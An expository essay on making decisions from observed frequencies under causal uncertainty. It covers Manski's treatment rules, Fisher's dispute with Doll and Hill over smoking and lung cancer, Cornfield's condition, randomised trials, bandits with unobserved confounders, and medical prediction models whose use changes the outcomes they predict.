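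In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with a disease that few survive, 27 of the 900 who had no treatment recovered (3%), as did 20 of the 100 who had a new drug (20%). The recovery rate could be as low as 2% if everyone had the drug and 2.7% if nobody did, so a planner using maximin withholds it. She passes up a possible gain of 89 percentage points to avoid a worst case that is 0.7 points lower. The worst cases depend on how many recoveries doctors have already seen with each option, so maximin favours the option they have mostly used.

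The other two rules have the opposite fault. Suppose that none of the 100 people who had the drug recovered. The effect of giving it to everyone is then between −12.7 and +87.3 points. With an even prior, the average effect is a gain of 37.3 points, so the planner gives everyone the drug even though nobody who took it recovered. Under minimax regret, she gives it to 87% of people. An even prior amounts to assuming that half of the 900 untreated people would have recovered with the drug, which is absurd for this disease.

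It is also unclear which quantity should have the uniform prior. For the 80 patients, if every effect in the range is equally likely, the probability that the treatment helps is 55%. If the doctor instead treats all values of the two unobserved recovery rates as equally likely, it is 59.5%. Hájek found the same problem in the classical interpretation of probability. A doctor who knows the disease can choose a more sensible prior, and Manski does not object to maximising expected welfare if she finds her probabilities credible. His other two rules are for people who don't have such probabilities.

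Another problem with minimax regret is that an option the planner rejects can change her choice between the others. Suppose she must treat everyone alike, and there are two possible cases. In the first, drug X cures 70% of patients and 40% recover without it. In the second, X cures 20% and 60% recover without it. The largest regret is 40 points for X and 30 for doing nothing, so she does nothing. Then drug Y becomes available, which would cure 95% in the first case and 10% in the second. The largest regrets are now 40 for X, 55 for doing nothing and 50 for Y, so she gives X. It seems odd that Y should make her switch to X. A defender can reply that doing nothing could now mean forgoing more cures, but X is no more effective than it was before.

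Splitting a population also means giving different treatments to people who are alike in every recorded respect. Manski (2025), in a chapter also called *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, considers the objection that a society may prefer equal treatment. In *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, he asks whether real democracies could carry out a policy of splitting.

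A single patient can't be split between treatment and no treatment, but she could draw lots with a 55% chance of treatment. Before the draw, her largest expected regret would be 24.75 points. After it, her largest possible regret is 45 points if she is treated and 55 if she isn't. If she draws no treatment, it is hard to see why she should abide by the result. Without the lottery, the minimax-regret choice is to take the treatment.

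### Small samples

So far the frequencies have been exact, but a planner with a small trial also has to allow for sampling error. The medical convention is to adopt a new treatment only if a statistical test finds it significantly better than the old one. These tests usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10–20% chance of missing one that is. Manski objects that the theory of testing doesn't justify this imbalance, and that the tests don't account for how much each mistake would harm patients. He prefers to judge a rule by its expected regret, which is the probability that it leads to the wrong treatment multiplied by the resulting loss.

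*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) combines sampling error with partial identification. It considers a planner whose experiment estimates an effect that may differ from the one she cares about, perhaps because the participants differ from her population. If the possible difference is small compared with the sampling error, she should adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive, as if there were no difference. If it is larger, under minimax regret she should randomise, and if it is very large, she should ignore the experiment. Randomising is unnecessary in the first case because sampling error already makes her choice vary from sample to sample.

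Exact solutions are hard to find outside simple cases. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, derive approximate solutions by letting the sampling error and the range of possible effects shrink together, so that neither dominates. One of their applications is to a planner who must combine estimates from several experiments. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, apply the theory to a hypothetical cut in eligibility for educational subsidies and admit that doing so takes "some leaps of faith". Guidance on how wide a planner should make the range of possible effects has developed more slowly than the mathematics.

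### Narrower limits

Many assumptions are too weak to fix the effect but can still narrow its limits. Manski describes a method that uses an instrumental variable, like the drug supply in the earlier example. Suppose the doctor assumes that patients who came when the drug was plentiful would, on average, have responded to each option in the same way as patients who came when it was scarce. The recovery rate for each option in the whole population must then fall within the limits for both groups.

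| | Supply plentiful | Supply scarce | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the treatment | 31–66% | 19–84% | 31–66% |
| Nobody has the treatment | 12.5–77.5% | 27.5–62.5% | 27.5–62.5% |

The effect is now known to lie between −31.5 and +38.5 points. A planner who minimises her maximum regret still treats 55% of the patients, but her maximum regret falls from 24.75 to 17.3 points.

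We earlier calculated an exact loss of ten points from the same supply figures. That calculation used only the patients whose treatment depended on the supply, and made the stronger assumption that the effect on everyone was the same as the effect on them. Many economists report the effect on this subgroup alone. Manski complains that they answer a question policy-makers don't have because they can answer it precisely. He also proposes a "law of decreasing credibility", which says that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

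Some assumptions are enough to determine the best action even though they leave the size of the effect uncertain. If the doctor knew that the treatment never prevented a recovery, the effect would be between 0 and 55 points. She would then treat everyone under all three rules, without needing to know how many patients the treatment helped. The adjusted rates give her reason to doubt this assumption, but the approach is useful. In the dispute over smoking and lung cancer, the two sides disagreed about whether smoking had any effect at all.

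### Fisher against Doll and Hill

Doll and Hill (1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients in British hospitals with 709 patients who had other conditions. Cigarette smokers were more common among the cancer patients, and heavy smokers especially so. *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the same issue of the *British Medical Journal*, reported their conclusion that smoking was an important factor in producing the disease.

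R. A. Fisher, who had done more than anyone to establish randomised experiments, was not convinced that smoking caused cancer. *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (Fisher, 1958) accepts the association but gives three possible explanations. Smoking might cause cancer, the early stages of cancer might cause smoking, or something else might cause both. Assigning people to smoke or not at random could rule out the last two, but nobody could forbid a thousand teenagers to smoke and force another thousand to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. Many later studies had confirmed the association, but Fisher regarded them as repetitions of the same kind of evidence.

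He took the second explanation seriously. Lung cancer develops over many years, and he suggested that slight inflammation might lead people to comfort themselves with cigarettes. He thought the third more likely. Strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer. People differ genetically too, and their genes might influence both their risk of cancer and whether they take up cigarettes, a pipe or nothing. Philosophers later turned this hypothesis into the smoking lesion.

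Fisher also argued from the data on inhaling. In Doll and Hill's first study, a smaller proportion of the cancer patients than of the other patients said they inhaled. Heavy smokers were more likely both to inhale and to have cancer, so one would expect more inhalers among the cancer patients even if inhaling had no effect. Fisher inferred that, among people who smoked the same amount, inhaling might be associated with less cancer. Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question, and Fisher was fairly annoyed that they left it out of their later survey of British doctors' smoking habits. The result was evidence against the simple theory that smoke causes cancer wherever it touches the lungs, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that smokers would get less cancer if they stopped.

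Fisher's other argument was that lung cancer was increasing faster among men, although smoking had increased much more among women. This argument is weaker if cancer takes decades to develop, since many of the women had started recently. *Causation, mediation and explanation* claims that the rapid rise in lung cancer effectively refuted the genetic hypothesis, presumably because a population's genes do not change that quickly. The rise does need some other explanation, and Fisher suggested better diagnosis and the growth of cities as causes. But genes could still have explained why smokers got more cancer than non-smokers at any one time, so the trends alone do not refute him.

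Seidenfeld reads Fisher as also doubting whether the data fixed the right reference class. On this reading, a smoker who accepted every figure could still ask whether the rate for smokers in general applied to him. Fisher's article gives ample grounds for such a doubt. Cancer rates differed between cigarette and pipe smokers, and between equally heavy smokers in towns and in the country. If genes mattered as well, the right class for a particular smoker would include only people of his own genetic type, and nobody had records of people's genetic types.

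### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

By the late 1950s, researchers had also recorded people's habits first and then tracked what happened to them. In one study, the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months. *The case against the cigarette* gives the rates of death from lung cancer as 12.8 per 100,000 man-years among men who had never smoked cigarettes and 127.2 among those who had, a ratio of 9.9.

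Manski's bounds are too wide to be useful here. If half of the men smoked, the yearly death rate would be between 0.06% and 50.06% if everyone smoked, and between 0.006% and 50.006% if nobody did. A planner who minimised her maximum regret on these figures would have 50.06% of men abstain and the rest smoke. The bounds are this wide because they allow that every non-smoker might die within a year of taking up cigarettes, and that every smoker might have died within a year without them. To narrow the bounds, she needs to judge which hidden causes are plausible.

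Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (2009), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, a reprint of a paper from 1959, argue from the sheer size of the excess risk. Suppose that smoking is harmless and a gene explains the whole association. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the smaller share of non-smokers who do. Let r₁ be the risk of lung cancer with the gene and r₀ the lower risk without it. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is then

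RR = [p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀] / [p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀]

Cornfield's condition is that

p₁/p₀ ≥ RR

To prove it, we multiply the smokers' risk by p₀ and the non-smokers' risk by p₁. Both products contain the term p₀p₁r₁. The remaining terms are p₀(1 − p₁)r₀ in the first and p₁(1 − p₀)r₀ in the second. The first cannot be larger because p₀ is smaller than p₁. So p₀ times the smokers' risk is at most p₁ times the non-smokers' risk, and rearranging this gives the condition.

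The gene must therefore be at least 9.9 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, more than 99% of smokers would have to. It must also raise the risk of cancer at least 9.9-fold, since the smokers' risk can't exceed r₁ and the non-smokers' risk can't be below r₀. A realistic gene would have to exceed both minimums. If it raised the risk twentyfold and 5% of non-smokers carried it, about 97% of smokers would need to carry it, 19 times the proportion among non-smokers.

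The figures for different amounts of smoking are even harder to explain in this way. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, reported lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. The gene would have to be at least 6.7 times as common among light smokers as among non-smokers, and at least 23.7 times as common among heavy smokers. Burney also reported that people who gave up smoking became less likely to get the disease, especially if they had stopped for a decade or more. So the gene would have to be less common among smokers who later quit than among those who continued, and least common among those who had quit longest ago.

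A hidden cause can more easily explain a weak association. In the 80-patient table, the treated recovered 1.25 times as often as the untreated, so a hidden cause of recovery would need to be at least 1.25 times as common among the treated to explain this difference. Men were three times as common among the treated, and this imbalance was enough to reverse the comparison.

The condition can also narrow the limits on an effect, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. Suppose that smoking multiplies everyone's risk by some number m, with or without the gene. The observed ratio of 9.9 is then at most m × p₁/p₀. If the gene is no more than four times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, m must be at least 9.9/4, or about 2.5. If the gene is up to eight times as common, m is still at least 1.2. Smoking could be harmless only if the gene were at least 9.9 times as common among smokers.

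Some later users state the condition more loosely. *The impossible confounder*, which applies this reasoning to Covid-19 vaccines, requires only that the product of the two ratios p₁/p₀ and r₁/r₀ be at least as large as the observed ratio. If the observed ratio is ten, a hidden cause that was 3.2 times as common among smokers and raised the risk 3.2-fold would pass this test. But such a cause could produce a ratio of at most 1.9, so passing the looser test is no reason to think that a hidden cause is responsible.

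Cornfield's argument does not rule out all of Fisher's explanations. Two independent genes, each 3.2 times as common among smokers, would together be ten times as common, so the condition applies to the combination and not to each gene separately. The argument also does not address Fisher's suggestion that early cancer makes people smoke. But Milo Schield, who writes about statistics teaching, says that it shifted the burden of proof onto those who denied causation. Before 1959, critics only had to point out that a gene might exist, but afterwards they needed one that divided smokers from non-smokers almost perfectly, and nobody had found such a gene.

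### Acting before the mechanism was known

Fisher himself thought it "perfectly rational" for a man who didn't care much about smoking to give it up as insurance against a danger he couldn't assess. This resembles minimax regret, because quitting would lose him only a minor pleasure if smoking is harmless, while continuing might kill him if it isn't.

A man who enjoyed smoking more could estimate his risk roughly. At the American Cancer Society's rates, about 2.5% of smokers and 0.3% of non-smokers would die of lung cancer over 20 years, ignoring other causes of death. Suppose he thought there was only a one in four chance that smoking explained the difference, and that otherwise a gene did. Smoking would then add 0.57 percentage points, or about one chance in 175, to his risk of dying of lung cancer. Stopping at 50 may reduce his risk by less than that, since Burney's figures suggest that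 the benefit takes years to appear. But he could weigh this added risk against the pleasure of smoking without deciding whether Fisher was right.

Fisher objected specifically to public campaigns, which would plant fear in perhaps a hundred million smokers without certain knowledge that they had anything to fear. His distinction is reasonable, because a campaign burdens people who have not chosen it. However, certainty is too high a standard when silence can also do harm. Even if a gene were four times as common among smokers, the lower limit of 2.5 implies that smoking caused at least 760 lung cancer deaths a year for every million smokers like those in the study. A health authority could reasonably warn people on that basis.

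Acting against smoking did not require knowing how smoke causes cancer. Hill (1965), in *The environment and disease*, wrote that the decisive question for preventive medicine is whether changing the suspected factor will change how often the disease occurs, and that finding out how it does so may take a great deal more research. Doll (2002), recalling a debate with Fisher before medical students in Cambridge, distinguished the claim that smoking was a cause of lung cancer from the claim that it was the cause. Only the first claim mattered to someone deciding whether to stop smoking. In the foreword to *Smoking and Health*, the Public Health Service's 1964 committee report, the Surgeon General likewise described the task as determining the direction of the evidence and acting on it.

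Not knowing the mechanism mattered more to smokers who wanted to do something less drastic than quit. Pipe smokers seemed to get less lung cancer than cigarette smokers, and Fisher listed several possible reasons, including the cigarette paper, the higher temperature at which cigarettes burn and the lighter fermentation of their tobacco. A smoker who hoped to protect himself by switching to a different brand or paper would have needed to know which of these reasons, if any, was right.

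## Producing new frequencies by experiment and by policy

Many agents can choose their own actions at random, even though nobody could randomly decide which teenagers would smoke. The man with a headache in Dawid's example has records of other people's aspirin use but doesn't know why they took it. If his headaches recur, he can collect his own records by shuffling ten cards marked "aspirin" with ten marked "nothing", drawing one at each of his next 20 headaches, and noting whether the pain goes within an hour. All the cases are then his own, and the severity of a headache no longer influences whether he takes aspirin for it.

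The experiment loses him some relief. Suppose that, unknown to him, 70% of his headaches go within the hour if he takes aspirin and 50% go if he doesn't. Leaving ten headaches untreated loses him two cases of relief on average. Ten of each is also a small sample, so there is an 18% chance that he will prefer the worse option, if he settles ties by a coin toss. Over the next 80 headaches, that risk loses him another 2.9 cases on average. If he kept drawing cards for all 100 headaches, he would lose ten cases on average.

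Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. They measure a method by its cumulative regret, the running total of what the agent loses by not always choosing the best option. In Thompson sampling, a popular method, the agent picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. The agent therefore experiments less as evidence builds up.

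### Why a coin helps

Suppose a coin flip decides who wears sunscreen on the beach. The share of people with skin type s among those who take action a, P(s | a), is then about the same as the share on the whole beach, P(s), so about 10% of both wearers and non-wearers burn easily. The crude rates now equal the adjusted ones, 4.8% with sunscreen and 15% without, so an agent who follows the simplest rule wears sunscreen.

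Adjustment corrects only for confounders that someone has recorded. Assigning actions by coin flip also prevents confounding by features that nobody has thought of, because the flip is unrelated to all of them.

Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, found randomization hard to reconcile with Bayesian decision theory. If an experimenter assigns expected utilities of 10 and 8 to two ways of allocating a treatment, tossing a coin between them has an expected utility of 9, so she should use the first. If both have an expected utility of 10, tossing the coin gains her nothing. Lindley also thought that the allocation she might have used but didn't is irrelevant to her analysis.

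He still thought that randomising was sensible advice, and explained why using exchangeability. Let αᵢ be the share of patients with some hidden feature i, βᵢ the chance that a patient with that feature gets the treatment, and γᵢ the chance that such a patient then recovers. The recovery rate among treated patients in the experiment is

Σᵢ γᵢβᵢαᵢ / Σᵢ βᵢαᵢ

A new patient chooses for her own reasons, after reading the results. If her choice is independent of the hidden feature, her chance of recovery with the treatment is

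Σᵢ γᵢαᵢ

The two are equal if βᵢ is the same for every i, because it then cancels out. Among Lindley and Novick's 80 patients, β was 75% for men and 25% for women. If coin flips had decided who was treated, making β 50% for both, about 40% of the treated and 50% of the untreated would have recovered, and the doctor could have relied on the combined recovery rates in the bottom row.

This argument requires only that the allocation is unconnected with anything that affects recovery. Lindley calls an allocation haphazard if the experimenter judges that it meets this condition, and he regards randomising as a convenient way to get one. Randomising doesn't always work. If ten of 20 patients have some feature and a lottery picks ten of the 20 for treatment, the chance that eight or more of those with the feature end up in the same group, treated or untreated, is only 2.3%. But if 100 such features,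 independent of one another, affect recovery, the chance that at least one is split this unevenly is 90%. Lindley reports that experimenters inspect a random allocation and draw again if, say, all the treated men share a blood type. He asks why they don't simply choose an allocation that would pass the inspection.

One reason to allocate patients by tossing a coin is that an experimenter who believes in her drug might otherwise choose an allocation that looks haphazard to her but gives the drug to the healthier patients. People who don't trust her judgement can also accept a coin toss. Lindley accepts that exchangeability is a personal judgement and that two people may analyse the same trial differently. That seems a good reason to use a method they can both accept in advance. Serious imbalances are also much rarer in a large trial than among 20 patients.

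### Limits of a trial

Randomising gives the effect in the population studied. Lindley then asks whether the reader is exchangeable with the patients in the trial. On a second beach, where half the people burn easily, 16% would burn with sunscreen and 35% without it, an effect of 19 percentage points instead of 10.2. If the first trial did not record skin type, people on the second beach cannot adjust its result for their own population.

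An agent's trust in a small trial should also depend on what she knew before it. Lindley compares 20 births in a maternity unit, all boys, with 20 tosses of a thumb tack that all land point up. His probability that the next baby is a boy is still only a little over 0.51, because the long-run share of boys is well known, but his probability that the next toss lands point up is nearly 1.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) remark in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* that experiments generally cost more than observing what people already do. Experiments are sometimes also unethical. For example, a doctor who is confident that a treatment saves lives can't withhold it from patients at random. The paper describes another limitation that would remain even if the trial were free, very large and carried out on exactly the right people.

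### The gambling machines

A casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half of the time. The casino has discovered that drunkenness and blinking together determine which machine a gambler chooses, although the gamblers don't know this. It builds machines that detect both and adjust their chances of paying out.

| Gambler | Lights | Machine the gambler goes for | Chance of winning on that machine | Chance on the other machine |
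|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | M2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

All four situations are equally common. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and assign each one to a machine at random. The chances of winning, which are the same for M1 and M2, are as follows.

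Gamblers choose freely: (10% + 20%) / 2 = 15%

A coin chooses: (10% + 50% + 40% + 20%) / 4 = 30%

Gamblers go against their inclination: (50% + 40%) / 2 = 45%

The casino passes the inspection while paying its ordinary customers half the legal minimum. M1 and M2 pay out equally often, both when gamblers choose freely and when machines are assigned at random, so neither set of data gives a gambler a reason to prefer one machine. Yet she can triple her chance of winning by noticing which machine she is about to play and then playing the other.

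A gambler wins more often by going against her inclination because the inclination is evidence about the hidden facts. If she is drawn to M1, she is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, and M2 pays better in both situations. Random assignment breaks the link between the hidden facts and the machine played, so it measures the average effect correctly. But it also mixes gamblers who get the machine they wanted, who win 15% of the time, with gamblers who get the other one, who win 45% of the time. For an agent who knows her inclination, the right reference class is people who had the same inclination before they acted, including some who went against it.

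The rule that Bareinboim and colleagues propose is to choose the machine a that maximises

E(payout if the gambler plays a | she was inclined to play x)

When a is the same as x, she can take this figure from records of free play, since those gamblers followed their inclinations. Otherwise, she needs an experiment that records each person's inclination first and then randomises. With only two machines, she can instead combine the figures she already has. Half of the people whom the inspectors sent to M2 had wanted to play it, so if p is the winning rate on M2 among those who had wanted M1,

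30% = ½ × 15% + ½ × p

which gives p = 45%. The records of free play, which were misleading as a guide to the machines, are useful again once there is an experiment to compare them with.

In the second example, the two kinds of data support opposite choices. Gamblers who choose freely win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2. Under random assignment, they win 35% on M1 and 37.5% on M2. Someone who trusted only the experiment would always play M2. But people inclined to M1 win 60% of the time on M2, and those inclined to M2 win 30% on M1, so going against one's inclination again wins 45% of the time overall.

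Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds of 1,000 plays each. In the first example, standard Thompson sampling lost about 150 wins per round compared with the best possible play. A version that accounted for inclinations lost about 11, and one that also started from the records of free play lost about one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the standard method's loss grows in proportion to the number of plays, because it compares averages that are tied.

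The method is harder to apply outside a casino. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) retells the example with rich and poor patients and objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, treat the conflict between getting the best result and respecting the agent's own choice as a trade-off to calculate. The method also requires the inclination to remain reliable evidence. A gambler who has learned always to switch may start to feel drawn to the other machine first, and her new inclination would then be poor evidence about the lights. If every customer began to switch, the casino would presumably change its payouts.

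### A policy that removes the reason for a low death rate

In the 1990s, a research project in the United States tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program learned simple rules from the records, including the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

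The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept asthma patients' death rate low. In the records that Caruana and colleagues analysed, 10.86% of the 14,199 patients died. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. The 5% rate makes them look like good candidates for home treatment, but sending 1,000 of them home would cause 150 extra deaths.

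The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because they could not inspect how the networks worked. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they feared that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They instead used a simpler model, in which an expert could find the figure for asthma and change it by hand. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate model that experts could also read and edit. It also associated asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. They suspect that patients with lung disease or a history of chest pain, like those with asthma, got earlier or more intensive care.

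Editing a model in this way requires causal knowledge that the frequencies don't supply. An expert can see that asthma should not lower the risk, but she also has to decide how much it raises the risk for a patient at home. The records contain little evidence about that because so few patients with asthma stayed at home. A trial could measure the effect, but Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

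If the hospital had followed the rule and kept records, it would have discovered its mistake, because asthma patients would have died more often than the model predicted. But refitting the model to the new records would have solved the problem only temporarily. The refitted model would have classified asthma patients as high-risk, the hospital would have sent them back to intensive care, and their death rate would have fallen until the model recommended home treatment again.

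### Predictions that come true and do harm

In other cases, the harm makes the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients radiotherapy helped.

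Here are some invented figures for 1,000 patients of each kind.

| | Predicted six-month survival | Survival when everyone had radiotherapy | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The policy causes 200 additional deaths within six months. A common test of such a model is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. A centre that checked only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

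Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They derive conditions for a simple setting. Doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose predicted probability of an outcome exceeds a threshold. The model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth, and the share of patients with each value does not change.

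1. The model is self-fulfilling if the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, whichever value of the feature a patient has. It is not self-fulfilling if the treatment makes the outcome less likely for both values. (Both results assume that no group is certain to have the outcome or certain to avoid it.)
2. The model is harmful exactly when the new policy withdraws the treatment from a group it was helping or gives it to a group it harms.

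Neither condition includes how well the model predicted outcomes in the old records. A change in the AUC can still be informative if one knows what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show what such a change means in this setting.

| New policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
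| Treat patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row covers many preventive drugs. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, those people have fewer heart attacks, and their outcomes become more like everyone else's. The policy's success therefore lowers the model's AUC, and a hospital might abandon the model because of the drop.

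Another common test is calibration: among patients given a 40% chance of an outcome, 40% should have it. The cancer centre's model fails this test under the new policy, since only 20% of those patients survive. The usual response is to update the model, so the centre would replace 40% with 20%, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look even stronger. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors adopt it only if, for every group, the treatment stayed the same or made no difference, which means the model has not improved anyone's treatment.

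The policy's worst effect may be that it stops producing the frequencies that would show it is wrong. Once no patient with a fast-growing tumour gets radiotherapy, the centre has no new treated cases to compare with the untreated ones. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors deny ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients because a model predicts poor survival, they may not notice when the machines have improved enough to save such patients. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that a prediction can interfere with learning even when it does not change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, her death seems to confirm their decision, just as it would have if treatment could have saved her.

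The 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues recommends a trial that randomises which doctors have access to the model and compares how their patients fare. This measures whether using the model helps, which is what the hospital wants to know. The preprint's formal results do not cover hospitals where doctors already treated some patients and not others, which is presumably the usual situation, but those hospitals need a trial at least as much.

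### Forecasts and effects

Some decisions need no trial because the act cannot change the outcome. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, give the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs to know only how likely rain is. They compare this with a policy-maker in a drought deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, who needs to know whether dancing makes rain more likely.

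Let X₀ be the act, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. Kleinberg and colleagues split the benefit of a small change in the act into two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first part is how much the act is worth at a given level of Y, so the agent has to predict Y. The second includes ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the act on Y. For the umbrella this effect is zero, so the agent only has to predict Y. For the rain dance the first part is zero, since dancing is useless unless it brings rain.

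The simplest rule can fail even for the umbrella. Suppose that rain lowers an agent's utility by 3, getting wet lowers it by another 5, and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 1. In the past, it has rained on 70% of the days when she carried one and on 10% of the days when she didn't, because she looked at the sky before leaving. With these frequencies, carrying it scores −1 − 0.7 × 3 = −3.1 and leaving it at home scores −0.1 × 8 = −0.8, so she leaves it at home, as if that made rain less likely. She should use the same forecast for both acts. If today's chance of rain is 50%, carrying the umbrella scores −2.5 and leaving it scores −4. She can base the forecast on any sign that predicts rain, without knowing what causes it, but she does need to know that umbrellas don't.

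Kleinberg and colleagues apply the idea to hip and knee replacements, which take months to recover from and are of little use to patients who die soon afterwards. They used the records of 65,395 older Americans who had the operation in 2010 to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery, then tested the predictions on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the 10% with the highest predicted risk. They estimate that giving this group's operations to suitable patients at average risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

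This is close to an umbrella decision if the operation has little influence on who dies after the first month. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because surgery itself causes some of them. They also checked that the riskiest patients did not seem to need the operation more than others. One weakness is that they used the records of people who had surgery to predict the risks of people who had not. If surgeons had turned some patients down for looking frail without recording it, those patients' true risk would be higher than the estimate.

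The pneumonia project also set out to make a forecast, but hospital admission changes a patient's chance of dying, so deciding whom to admit required an estimate of that effect. The same is true of decisions about radiotherapy. A rain forecast, by contrast, is just as accurate if everyone in town acts on it.
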